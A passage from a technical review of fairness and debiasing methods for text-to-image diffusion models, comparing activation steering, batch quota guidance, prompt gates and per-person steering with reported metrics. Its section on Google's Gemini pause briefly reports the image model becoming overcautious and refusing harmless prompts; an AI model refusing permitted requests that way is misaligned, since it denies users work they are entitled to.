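Steering six random layers achieves about two-thirds of FairFlow's average gain, though six random layers out of 24 would include one or two hubs on average. It also preserves more fidelity, with an average MUSIQ score of 0.745 compared with 0.715 for the hubs. Stronger steering at the random layers might have closed part of the fairness gap, but no published variant tests this. Choosing layers by tracing therefore improves fairness at a fixed strength, but the attribute doesn't seem to depend on only six layers.

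The failure of the untrained raw difference is more surprising. At the first hub, the average difference between the target and source activations minimises the first term of FairFlow's loss, which has by far the largest weight. The advantage of training must therefore come from something else, such as the match to the final prediction, the way the layers interact, or stopping before the loss reaches its minimum. If the raw version averaged over only a few prompt pairs, differences in background may also have obscured the attribute. Removing each term of the loss in turn and testing the resulting vectors would help to settle this.

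### Explicit prompts and open prompts

ICM and FairFlow differ on which layers determine gender. ICM identifies self-attention near the middle of a U-Net, while FairFlow identifies a few layers at the beginning, middle and end of a transformer, including some that take the attribute from the text. The architectures differ, and a multimodal transformer has no separate cross-attention to compare. The prompts may also matter, because FairFlow's tracing uses prompts that specify gender, while ICM's standard procedure uses prompts that don't.

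Zaleska and colleagues tested whether a model's activations differ when it chooses an attribute itself and when the prompt specifies it. They trained probes to tell the two cases apart, for example images in which the model had chosen a man without being asked and images from the prompt "a photo of a man". The probes reached 62% accuracy for men, 71% for women and 89% for younger people, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the model handles implicit choices and explicit instructions through distinct mechanisms.

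The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Adding a word to the prompt can change the activations in ways unrelated to how the model determines gender, and a probe can use any such change.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the difference matters little in practice. Steering vectors from open prompts gave a gender discrepancy of 0.089, compared with 0.087 for vectors from explicit prompts. The open prompts preserved the original images better, with a similarity of 0.883 compared with 0.850. The explicit-prompt results are identical to ICM's main results for gender, so those main results seem to come from probes trained on prompts that name the gender, contrary to the basic idea of the method.

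FairFlow is further evidence that directions learned from explicit prompts transfer, since they rebalance the images generated from open prompts. Its account of what the hubs do is less certain to apply to open prompts, because Chen and colleagues identified the layers that bring in the attribute by measuring attention to the attribute word, and "a photo of a doctor" contains no such word. A better test would use two seeds that produce a man and a woman from the same open prompt, swap one layer's activations between the runs, and check whether the perceived gender changes.

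### When the attribute becomes fixed

The methods also differ in timing. FairFlow steers from the first step until the noise level falls to 0.7. ICM doesn't steer during the first 15 steps because its probes are less accurate there. The tenfold saving from using five steps suggests about 50 steps in total, so ICM probably starts about 30% of the way through. The two windows may overlap, because the usual samplers for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 take extra steps at high noise levels, so FairFlow's window can cover well over 30% of the steps.

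*LightFair* gives a theoretical argument for steering in the later denoising steps. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so fine detail is much weaker than broad shapes. The added noise is equally strong at every frequency, so broad shapes emerge from it first. *LightFair* treats occupation as a broad shape and gender as fine detail, and concludes that gender appears in the later steps. Its method uses the original text encoder for the first quarter of denoising and the debiased one for the rest.

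Their own experiment suggests that gender is determined earlier, even if it may become visible late. Bias fell only when the debiased encoder took over within the first quarter of denoising. When it took over later, the images were about as biased as without it. Taking over too early added stray objects, so the researchers settled on the one-quarter mark. With that setting, the difference between the shares of men and women, which equals the deviation ratio for two groups, fell from 0.73 to 0.30 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

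ICM can apparently start at a later denoising step than a debiased text encoder on the same model because it intervenes more forcefully. Debiasing the text encoder removes the bias towards men, which may not be enough once a male face has begun to form. ICM pushes the image towards a chosen group and can override that face.

Chakraborty and colleagues provide more direct measurements, although their prompts all name the gender. At each step, they decoded the network's current estimate of the finished picture. They recorded when the difference in layout between the "man" and "woman" runs reached 80% of its final size, and when the requested gender was recognisable in 90% of the estimates. In a separate test, they started generation with one gender's prompt and switched to the other's partway through.

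| Model | Layout difference at 80% | Gender recognisable | Point of the switch | Images showing the new gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 12% of steps | 26% of steps | 40% of steps | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 11% | 21% | 36% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 11% | 11% | 21% | 50% |
| PixArt-Σ | 25% | 35% | 40% | 100% |

When the prompt switched gender after the first 21% of the denoising steps, half the FLUX.1-dev images kept the first gender. In PixArt-Σ, a transformer with separate cross-attention layers, the switch always worked, so no single starting step for steering will suit every model.

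The researchers also used the average of the "man" and "woman" predictions up to the same point, then the requested prompt alone. The requested gender appeared in at least 95% of images on every model, including 98.6% on FLUX.1-dev. So the later steps can still determine gender if the early steps favoured neither. With an occupation prompt, the early steps usually favour one gender, which is a reason to steer before that happens.

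There is less evidence from prompts that leave gender open. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) tracked FLUX.1 on prompts such as "A photo of an Iranian person". In one example, age and a beard formed within the first three steps and gender at step 7, and these attributes hardly changed after step 20.

*FairGen* (2025), which guides the latent instead of a layer's activations, found that guidance limited to the first quarter of the steps left more bias, because later denoising weakened its effect. Guidance in the last quarter reduced prompt alignment, so the researchers chose the middle quarter. Chen and colleagues report no comparison of windows for FairFlow and cite earlier work for the claim that high-level attributes form early. FairFlow's results show that early steering works, but not that its window is the best.

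The step at which steering starts also affects what else changes in the picture. ICM's examples keep more of the original composition when steering begins later. Early steering can alter the layout, including what the person is doing. If FairFlow's training pairs show men at work and women posing, its vectors may encode the pose along with the gender. A generator could then draw equal numbers of male and female engineers but show only the men using machines. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zaleska and colleagues measured this.

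Chakraborty and colleagues chose each model's switching point with a calibration that would also suit steering. They tried several values on separate seeds and looked for the latest one at which the requested gender appeared almost as often as in ordinary generation. On FLUX.1-dev no value met this standard, so they used the smallest they had tried, 6 steps. An operator could likewise start steering at the latest step that still achieves the target shares, which would preserve as much of the original layout as possible. However, the calibration needs a reasonably large sample. Theirs used 120 images per candidate value, from only three seeds per occupation, and in a later test on FLUX.1-dev, 4 steps worked at least as well as 6.

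## Guiding a batch of images towards set proportions

A steering method also needs a way to choose which group each image should show. SDisc, RespoDiff and ICM draw the group at random. Random draws often miss the target proportions, so even perfect steering has a sampling floor. The draws also don't depend on what is already in the picture, so steering may push a face that clearly looks like a woman's towards "man" and leave a more ambiguous face alone.

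The alternative is to generate a batch of images together and fill a quota for each group, starting with the images already closest to that group. Fewer images then need a drastic change.

### Balancing Act

In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of image matters. They sorted faces by their distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary and steered them from "woman" to "man". The half nearer the boundary changed cleanly, but the further half came out distorted.

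Their method appears as BAct in the comparison with RespoDiff. On a face generator, it works as follows:

1. Label about 2,000 photographs with an existing classifier.
2. Run each photograph backwards through the generator to obtain its bottleneck activations at every denoising step.
3. For each step, train a linear predictor of the attribute from those activations.
4. Generate a batch of images together. At every step, average the predictor's probabilities over the batch to estimate its mix, p̂.
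5. Shift the activations of every image to bring p̂ closer to the target.

The update for image i is

h_i′ = h_i − γ · ∇_{h_i} L(p̂, p_target)

where L measures the distance between the two mixes and γ is the steering strength. For two groups, let q_i be the predicted probability that image i shows a woman, and let v be the direction in which the predictor's log-odds for "woman" rise fastest. The push on image i is then proportional to q_i(1 − q_i) · v. This factor is 0.25 for a face rated 50% likely to be a woman, but only about 0.05 for one rated 5% or 95%, so ambiguous faces move about five times as far. Ordinary classifier guidance towards "woman" has the factor 1 − q_i instead, which is largest for the faces least like women. Combined with a random draw, this helps to explain the distortion.

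On the face generator, Balancing Act reduced fairness discrepancy for gender from 0.178 to 0.049, while the same predictors with randomly assigned groups reduced it only to 0.113. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, the two approaches were almost equal, at 0.024 and 0.026 for gender and 0.093 and 0.097 for firefighters. Papers on rival methods also reported much weaker results for Balancing Act. On the four-occupation benchmark that DiffLens used, it scored 0.222 for gender, 0.506 for age and 0.544 for race, and the race score was barely better than the base model's.

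The need for labels limits the method. A predictor trained on celebrity photographs did not work on Stable Diffusion, so Parihar and colleagues had to generate 10,000 new images with prompts that named the gender. An operator would have to repeat this for every attribute and every model.

Because the method averages probabilities, it can meet its target with ambiguous faces. Ten faces that each look 50% likely to be a woman's have the same average as five that are clearly women's and five that are clearly men's. Parihar and colleagues also averaged probabilities when they calculated fairness discrepancy, although with a different classifier, so their scores may not reveal the problem.

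### Score guidance

*Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* (Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh, 2026) replaces the trained predictor with a short text or eight example images for each group. In the text version, CLIP compares the current estimate of each finished picture with a text such as "a female person". If half the batch should show women, the method tags the half most similar to that text as female and the rest as male. The tags then stay fixed, and the method adjusts each image's bottleneck activations to make its estimate more similar to the text for its tag.

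The example version averages the eight images into an anchor for each group. It tags images by their distance from an anchor, then moves each one to within a set distance of its own anchor. This version was more effective than the text version. For doctors on SDXL, fairness discrepancy fell from 0.277 to 0.005 with examples and to 0.111 with text. It is also faster, taking about 2.4 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 7.5 times for text.

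Pulling images towards an average can make them look alike. With one example per group, the average LPIPS difference between generated images was 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the unsteered generator. With eight examples, the usual setting, it was 0.64, so there was no loss of variety by this measure. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes each group has a single typical appearance, which is questionable for broad categories such as "Asian" or "old".

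### Clusters instead of named attributes

Both methods require the operator to name the attribute. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2026), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead look for groups in the model's own output. They generate 2,000 images from one prompt and train a small network to predict each finished image's CLIP vector from the diffusion model's bottleneck activations. The predicted vectors are easier to cluster than the raw activations, which didn't separate by gender. An algorithm divides the predicted vectors into clusters and splits the larger clusters again. During generation, the method estimates how the batch is spread over the clusters and nudges the activations towards a more even spread, much as Balancing Act does.

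With two clusters, which happened to correspond to men and women, fairness discrepancy for gender fell from 0.317 to 0.009 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one set of sample images, the share of men rose from 22% to 44%. Finer clusters also reduced the discrepancy for race (from 0.387 to 0.237) and age (from 0.488 to 0.272), but FID rose from 72 to 87. Clusters learned from "a photo of a person" also worked for occupations, reducing the deviation ratio for doctors from 0.78 to 0.18.

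The method can also balance attributes that nobody specified. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", the number of scenes without people fell from 20 of 32 to 16 of 32, though a change of four images could easily be due to chance.

Balancing clusters can still leave groups of people unbalanced. Each cluster has a weight of 1/(d + 1), where d is its depth in the hierarchy, starting at 0. Suppose men form one undivided cluster at depth 0 and women form three clusters at depth 1. The weights are 1 for men and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for women, so the target is 40% men. An operator also cannot request a particular age mix unless a cluster happens to match an age group. Vardhana and colleagues concede that clusters may not correspond to concepts people recognise.

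### Debias Anything: naming an attribute without labels

*Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) introduces a method that lets an operator describe any attribute in words, without labelled images. The method relies on SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP.

SigLIP 2 learned from finished pictures, but guidance has to start while the image is still noisy. One option is to give it the network's current estimate of the finished picture, as score guidance does with CLIP. Early in generation, that estimate is a blurred average of many possible pictures. The researchers instead train an adapter, a small network that predicts the finished picture's vector from the generator's internal activations. They add noise to a clean image x, pass the noisy version z through the frozen generator and minimise

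L = 1 − E⟨φ(h(z), σ), e(x)⟩

Here φ is the adapter, h(z) the activations, σ the noise level and e(x) the encoder's vector for the clean image. The angle brackets denote cosine similarity.

On a small face generator, guiding through the adapter reduced fairness discrepancy for eyeglasses from 0.614 to as low as 0.156. Applying the encoder to the blurred estimate never reduced it below 0.489. For gender, the two approaches worked about equally well, perhaps because gender is easier to see than glasses in a blurred face.

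For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the adapter reads the bottleneck and four decoder blocks. Its training images came from prompts that didn't mention gender, age or race. The prompts did include the four occupations used in the evaluation, so the results may be worse for other occupations. Generating the 50,000 images and training the adapter took about 17 hours on one graphics card, and the same adapter was used for every attribute.

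The attribute enters through pairs of sentences. For gender, the direction is

Δ = (e("a photo of a woman") − e("a photo of a man")) / ‖e("a photo of a woman") − e("a photo of a man")‖

Subtracting one sentence's vector from the other removes what they have in common. The image's score is the dot product of Δ with the adapter's output, and it rises as the emerging picture looks more like a woman. With three or more groups, each group has its own direction, calculated against a neutral sentence such as "a photo of a person". The exact wording seems to matter little. In a test on six faces, five different sentence pairs for gender all changed the same two faces.

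### Assigning groups across the batch

At every guided step, the method gives each image a group. Let a_ik be the score of image i for group k. The method chooses the assignment π that maximises the total

Σ_i a_{i,π(i)}

while giving each group exactly its quota. Suppose a batch of four images needs two women and two men:

| Image | Woman score | Man score | Woman minus man | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
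| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | man |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | woman |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | woman |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | man |

Every image is closer to "man", so without a quota all four would be men. Assigning the second and third images to "woman" loses the least, and the total is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.7. A random draw could assign the first and fourth to "woman", for a total of 1.0. With two groups, ranking the images by the difference is enough. For more groups, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every combination.

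Score guidance would give the same result here, but it ranks images only by their similarity to the first group, in this case women. If the third image's man score were 0.8, making the first and second images women would give the highest total, 1.8. Score guidance would still make the second and third images women, for a total of 1.7.

The method then moves each image towards its assigned group:

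P_i′ = P_i + γσ² · ∇_{z_i} a_{i,π(i)}

P_i is the network's current estimate of the finished picture, and γ is the steering strength. Debias Anything reads the activations but changes the network's prediction, whereas Balancing Act changes the activations. Debias Anything also pushes some images towards "woman" and others towards "man", so ambiguous faces don't meet its aim. It reassigns images at each step, so an image can switch groups if its early score was misleading.

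### Keeping the images varied

Guiding images towards a sentence tends to favour typical pictures. d'Audiffret and colleagues show six images of women from the face generator, some looking or turning away from the camera. After fairness guidance, three had become men, and all six faces were centred and facing the camera.

The researchers therefore add a diversity term, which favours less typical images. It takes the current estimate of the finished picture, adds fresh noise and runs the network on the result. The adapter then supplies a vector for the original noisy image, m, and one for the re-noised version, m_s:

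f_div = 1 − ⟨m, m_s⟩

A typical face comes back almost unchanged, so the term is close to 0. The term is larger for an unusual face, which comes back looking more typical. Guidance that increases f_div therefore moves images away from the most common ones.

On the small face generator, the diversity term improved fairness discrepancy for gender from 0.031 to 0.006, averaged over five runs. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, rose from 6.26 to 6.43 for gender and from 6.62 to 6.91 for eyeglasses, but FID for eyeglasses worsened from 11.5 to 12.4. The gains were modest. The researchers did not count poses, so the evidence that the term prevents frontal faces is mainly a few example images.

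### Results on faces and on Stable Diffusion

d'Audiffret and colleagues ran three methods on a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits. The table gives fairness discrepancy followed by FID. The two settings of Debias Anything differ in steering strength, and both include the diversity term.

| Attribute | Unsteered | Score guidance, examples | Balancing Act | Debias Anything, quality setting | Debias Anything, fairness setting |
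|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.257 / 54.9 | 0.001 / 64.7 | 0.043 / 50.1 | 0.050 / 48.7 | 0.008 / 50.0 |
| Race | 0.606 / 62.8 | 0.012 / 65.4 | 0.182 / 52.0 | 0.147 / 52.7 | 0.008 / 58.0 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.666 / 73.9 | 0.075 / 66.8 | 0.187 / 50.5 | 0.184 / 45.2 | 0.065 / 59.8 |

Debias Anything uses no labels, yet at its quality setting it roughly matches Balancing Act, though its FID is clearly better only for eyeglasses. Its fairness setting achieves almost perfect balance for gender and race. Each result comes from a single run of 10,000 images. The FID reference sets are balanced, so better balance alone lowers FID.

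The table also suggests that earlier scores were too favourable, probably because they averaged uncertain probabilities. *Balancing Act* gives the same unsteered generator a score of 0.251 for eyeglasses, which would mean that about 32% of its faces wear glasses, although only about 5% of the training portraits show them. The new score of 0.666, based on counting definite labels, corresponds to a more plausible 3%. By the new count, Balancing Act raises the share to about 37%, a large improvement but well short of the nearly equal shares reported in the original paper.

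Score guidance balances the groups well in both sets of tests, but the results for image quality conflict. Tiwary and colleagues report an FID of 34.6 for gender, far better than the unsteered generator's 54.6. In the new tests, score guidance had an FID ten points worse than the unsteered generator's. d'Audiffret and colleagues suspect that the original paper used a different reference set. Its unsteered scores are identical to those in *Balancing Act*, so if d'Audiffret and colleagues are right, the reported improvement may come from comparing FIDs computed against different references.

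On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Debias Anything reduced fairness discrepancy to 0.200 for gender, 0.206 for age and 0.195 for race on the four-occupation benchmark. It was the only method compared that scored below 0.21 on all three. But ICM, DiffLens and SDisc had lower average discrepancies across the three attributes (0.162, 0.165 and 0.177, compared with 0.200). The advantages of Debias Anything are that it is consistent across attributes and needs no labels. The paper doesn't compare results with and without the diversity term on Stable Diffusion, so the term's effect on a text-to-image model is unclear.

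FID improved from 120.1 to between 110.6 and 114.7. Prompt alignment fell by 0.004 to 0.010, which the researchers consider negligible. But these scores are probably rescaled cosines, in which case the loss is 0.9 to 1.9 points on the usual CLIP scale, which is not trivial.

The remaining imbalance varies greatly between occupations:

| Attribute | Doctor | Firefighter | Nurse | Receptionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
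| Gender | 0.021 | 0.104 | 0.296 | 0.378 |
| Age | 0.092 | 0.276 | 0.077 | 0.381 |
| Race | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.174 |

The quota fixes how many images the method pushes towards each group, but not how many end up showing that group. About 77% of the receptionist images still showed women. If every image assigned to "woman" showed a woman, only about 46% of those assigned to "man" showed a man.

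d'Audiffret and colleagues explain that Stable Diffusion almost never draws male nurses or receptionists by default, and that guidance can only make existing possibilities more likely. But the model can draw them. DiffLens nearly balanced gender on the same four occupations, and RespoDiff did so for nurses on the very similar version 1.4. The obstacle therefore seems to be this kind of guidance, or an adapter that saw few such images, and not a limit of the generator.

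Some of the age imbalance may come from a mismatch in definitions. The labeller's youngest group is 0 to 19, but guidance towards "a young person" probably produces many people in their twenties.

### Requests for a single image

Batch methods suit someone who wants 100 pictures of doctors, but many users want only one. With a batch of one and a target of equal shares, Balancing Act would steer the image towards a face that its predictor rates 50% likely to be a woman's. Debias Anything would assign the image to a single group, which the operator would have to choose.

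However, large batches are not essential. In tests of Balancing Act on the face generator, fairness discrepancy for gender fell from 0.108 with batches of 2 to 0.062 with 10 and 0.049 with 50, and larger batches improved it little further. FID was also much worse with batches of 2 (60.1) than with batches of 10 (50.5).

An operator could pool requests from several users, but only if their prompts were similar. In a mixed batch of nurses and mechanics, the assignment with the highest total score would usually make the nurses women and the mechanics men, which would meet the quota but leave the stereotype intact. To avoid this, the operator could keep a running count for each prompt and assign the next image to whichever group is behind, but could then no longer choose the image that is easiest to change.

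Another approach is to calculate the correction before generation starts. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) uses Jeffrey's rule, which changes the shares of the groups but keeps the relative probabilities of images within each group. Each group's weight is its target share divided by its share of the model's normal output. If women make up 10% of that output and the target is 50%, images of women get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and images of men get 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Since these weights don't depend on the other images in a batch, the method could in principle serve single requests, although the shares would again vary by chance. It still needs a classifier trained for the attribute. So does *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026), which has the same goal for generators that take no prompt.

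## Deciding which prompts and which people to steer

SDisc and RespoDiff pick a demographic group for every image without checking whether the prompt already determines it. Someone who types "a photo of a male nurse" has chosen a gender, and a picture of a named historical figure or a real event should match the facts. A debiasing system therefore has to recognise which prompts it should not steer. It also has to choose a group for each person when a picture contains several people.

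### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that users who ask for football players may want to see a range of people, but that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce exactly that.

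Raghavan named two causes. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. He didn't say whether the tuning changed users' prompts, the underlying image model (Imagen 2) or both. The case therefore shows why a check is necessary, but we can't tell from it which technique failed.

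Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the same kind of error in other models. They compiled 756 records of groups who took part in historical events, with the participants' race or gender. GPT-4o assigned these labels from Wikipedia articles, and two people who checked 130 of them judged about 93% correct. The researchers then asked the models for pictures of each group, with and without an added instruction such as "from diverse racial groups".

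For each picture, they checked which of seven racial groups appeared and compared the result with the record. DALL-E 3 got 65% of the groups right without the instruction and 57% with it. Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy fell from 64% to 60%.

The paper's headline figure, a 182% rise in divergence from the true level of diversity, is less informative because it averages a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for gender in DALL-E 3. The gender figure is large mainly because the starting value was small. The gender results for one instruction are also identical for both models on all four measures, which suggests a copying error.

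### How EquiSteer checks the prompt

*EquiSteer*, published in July 2026, describes a method that looks for a stated attribute in the network's own activations. It builds on CASteer, a method for removing concepts, and needs no training. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Run 126 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "a man smiling" and "a woman smiling", and compare the cross-attention outputs. This gives a steering vector for each gender at every cross-attention layer and denoising step.
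2. When a user's prompt arrives, run the first denoising step. At one chosen layer, calculate how strongly each image position points along each steering vector, and keep the highest value.
3. Compare this score with a threshold. If the score for either gender is above its threshold, generate the image without steering.
4. Otherwise, pick a gender at random.
5. At every cross-attention layer and step, remove whatever gender signal the activations already contain.
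6. Add the vector for the chosen gender, then restore each activation's original length.

The check in steps 2 and 3 is called the gate. For group a, its score and threshold are

d_a = max_k (h_k · s_a)

threshold_a = ½ · (mean d_a for specific prompts + mean d_a for neutral prompts)

where h_k is the activation at image position k and s_a is the steering vector. The maximum lets a single region, such as a face, trigger the gate. The researchers set the gender thresholds with pictures of cleaners and counsellors, for example "a photo of a cleaner" and "a photo of a male cleaner", using ten seeds for each prompt.

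Steps 5 and 6, before the rescaling, are

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h + αs_a

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the steering vectors of all groups, so the first term removes every component of h in those directions. The strength α is the average score at the same layer and step for prompts that name group a, which sets the new signal to the level an explicit request would produce.

In an example with invented numbers, each activation has two components, and the steering vectors are (1, 0) for "woman" and (−1, 0) for "man". Neutral prompts average 2 on either score and specific prompts average 6, so both thresholds are 4. "A photo of a female nurse" scores 7 for "woman", which is above the threshold, so EquiSteer doesn't steer it. "A photo of a nurse" scores 3 for "woman" and less for "man", both below the threshold, so EquiSteer steers it.

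If the random choice is "man", the removal step changes an activation of (3, 8) to (0, 8), and steering with a strength of 6 then changes it to (−6, 8). Restoring the original length of about 8.5 gives roughly (−5.1, 6.8). Without the removal step, the sum would be only (−3, 8), because the existing "woman" signal would cancel half of the new one.

The researchers tested these components on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight occupations. They measured the gap between women's share of the images and one half, which is half the deviation ratio. Adding the vectors reduced the average gap from 0.403 to 0.165, and removing the old signal first reduced it to 0.095. But removal also made it easier to override the user's prompt. When the prompt specified a man, at most 73% of the images showed one without the gate, compared with about 99% with it.

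The gate also appeared to reduce the gap on neutral prompts to 0.051. This is odd, because the gate can only turn steering off. Turning it off could reduce the gap if steering had pushed some occupations past one half, or the test runs may have differed in some other way.

### How often the gate errs

*EquiSteer* covers Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and SANA, a diffusion transformer with separate cross-attention layers. On the three newer models, at least 97% of images for each occupation kept the gender specified in the prompt. The table shows the average gap on neutral prompts for three of the models, in the main test and in a later test of different thresholds. Both EquiSteer columns use the default threshold.

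| Model | Base model | EquiSteer, main test | EquiSteer, threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.403 | 0.051 | 0.253 |
| SDXL | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.120 |
| SANA | 0.473 | 0.097 | 0.153 |

The two tests used the same occupations and wording, and the base models scored almost the same in both. The second test used 100 images per occupation instead of 1,000, but that would add at most about 0.04 to the gap. EquiSteer removed 87% of the imbalance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one test and 41% in the other. A third set of SDXL images had a gap of 0.239. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

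The gate's reported error rates are low. In its weakest case, detecting one of the two genders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it wrongly blocked steering for 5% of neutral prompts and failed to block it for 3% of prompts that specified a gender. Such a miss does no harm when the randomly chosen gender matches the one requested.

The threshold test suggests that wrongful blocking can be much more common. Doubling the thresholds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced the gap from 0.253 to 0.113. If the gate blocked no neutral prompts at the doubled thresholds, and blocked images were as skewed as the base model's, then the default gate blocked steering for about 44% of the neutral images. The same calculation gives about 20% for SDXL and SANA.

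A likely reason is that "nurse" and "CEO" carry gender associations, which can raise the score even when the prompt has no explicit gender word, perhaps more than "cleaner" and "counsellor" did during calibration. If so, the gate tends to block steering on the prompts that need it most.

Raising the threshold preserves explicit requests on some models but not on others. With doubled thresholds, SDXL's gender gap fell to 0.060 and at least 98% of explicit gender requests still succeeded. On SANA, the same change reduced the success rate to 56% for requests for men and 59% for women. For race on SDXL, doubling the thresholds left the gap unchanged but cut successful requests from 86% to 62%. Longer prompts also tend to produce higher scores, so they block steering more often. An operator would have to calibrate the gate separately for each model and attribute, using prompts like those users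 write.

Even a perfect gate only restores the base model's behaviour, which may be wrong. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image, another text-to-image model, drew a man in every sampled image for "a woman mover helping with relocation". For such prompts, steering towards the requested gender would be better than not steering.

### Historical scenes, brides and names

The published tests of EquiSteer's gate use occupations and plain descriptions of people. They don't include historical scenes, words that imply a gender, or personal names.

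"A photo of a bride" would probably trigger the gate because the word is strongly associated with women, and most users would want that result. But the gate measures the strength of the association, not whether the word itself specifies a gender. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws 99% of nurses as women, so "nurse" may score almost as high as "bride". Comparing the scores of words such as "bride", "nun", "nurse" and "ballerina" would show whether any threshold can separate words that are gendered by definition from words that are gendered only by stereotype.

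*EquiSteer* tested its gate on less visible attributes, including religion, disability and wealth. The gate's score perfectly separated prompts such as "a muslim man" from "a man" on both SDXL and SANA. However, each comparison used a single pair of prompts, with 20 images from each. This shows that the added words change the activations, but not that the gate would recognise the same attribute when it is worded differently or only implied.

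Names raise a further problem because each attribute has its own gate. "George Washington" might trigger the gender gate but not the race gate, since captions rarely mention his race. EquiSteer would then keep him male and pick his race at random, which is the kind of error Google described. A name that is rare in the training data might trigger neither gate, even if most readers would infer a gender from it.

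The closest published test of historical prompts is of a different method, FairImagen, which removes demographic information from the prompt's embedding. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Stable Diffusion 3 produced some women when a demographic group was added to each image's prompt, but still produced mostly men with FairImagen.

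Fu and colleagues interpret this as FairImagen preserving the prompt's meaning. But with gender removed from the text, the denoising network generates men by default for these prompts, so the result doesn't show that FairImagen can distinguish a historical fact from a stereotype. On ordinary occupations, where the aim was balance, it scored 0.56 for gender on the scale where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.73 for the added descriptions.

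### Pictures with several people

EquiSteer makes one random choice per image and adds the same vector at every image position. With the prompt "three doctors", half the pictures could show three women and half three men, so the overall shares would be equal but no picture would include both. The gate also applies to the whole image, so in "a male doctor and a nurse", the word "male" can prevent steering for the nurse as well.

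Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested a separate correction for each person in October 2026. Their method, Spatially Gated Steering, has these steps on FLUX.1-dev:

1. Run the first four of 21 denoising steps normally.
2. Read the attention between image tokens in the later layers. A small extra network uses these patterns to predict a mask for each person, on a grid of 32 by 32 positions.
3. Assign each person one of eight combinations of race and gender at random.
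4. For the next six steps, run the network once normally and once more for each person, with the prompt's embedding shifted towards that person's assigned group.
5. Apply each change only inside the corresponding mask, then finish the image normally.

The combined prediction is

v = v_base + λ · Σ_i M_i ⊙ (v_i − v_base)

where v_base is the normal prediction, v_i is the prediction for person i's assigned group, M_i is the mask and λ is a strength, set to 4. The symbol ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the change position by position. The method reads activations to find the people, but it steers by changing the text embedding and the network's prediction, not by adding a vector to a layer.

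The mask network has only 1.2 million parameters and learned from 1,440 generated pictures of two to five people. It worked best when steering started about a fifth of the way through denoising. Starting at step 2 changed race and gender more reliably but damaged the background, and starting at step 6 left too little time to change those attributes.

The main test covered 30 occupations and groups of two to four people, with 4,500 images per method on each model. The within-image diversity score is 0 if everyone in a picture has the same combination of race and gender, and 1 if no two people share one. The comparison method, Embedding Arithmetic, adds one vector to the embedding of the whole prompt.

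| Model and method | Within-image diversity | Deviation ratio, race | Deviation ratio, gender | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 | 0.321 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Embedding Arithmetic | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 | 0.236 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Spatially Gated Steering | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 | 0.318 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, base | 0.549 | 0.615 | 0.367 | 0.325 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Embedding Arithmetic | 0.319 | 0.069 | 0.303 | 0.323 |
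| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Spatially Gated Steering | 0.832 | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.324 |

The single vector nearly balanced race overall but made the people within each picture more alike. Separate steering made the pictures much more varied with almost no loss of prompt alignment. In a study, 65 participants rated its images as more diverse than those of each alternative in 88% to 90% of their judgments.

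Gender balance on FLUX.1-dev improved only slightly. The deviation ratio was still 0.504, which means that about three-quarters of the faces, pooled over all occupations, were the same gender.

Accuracy falls as the number of people in a picture grows. The perceived race matched the assigned one for 84% of people in groups of two, but only 64% in groups of four. Using more accurate masks, taken from the finished unsteered pictures, raised the figure for groups of four to 70%, so poor masks explain only a small part of the failures. The extra passes increase the running time from 7.8 seconds to 12.3 for two people and 16.8 for four.

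Spatially Gated Steering doesn't check the prompt, so it would also change the gender of people in "four male doctors". Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön propose a program that reads the prompt and turns off steering for people whose attributes the prompt specifies. EquiSteer has the complementary weakness of lacking a separate gate for each person, and the paper proposes adding one. Neither paper tests its proposal.

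### Prompt rewriting in commercial systems

Commercial image generators often use a language model to expand the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Users usually can't turn this step off, and web interfaces don't show the revised text. The revised prompt can describe each person separately, so it can produce a mixed group without masks or extra denoising passes.

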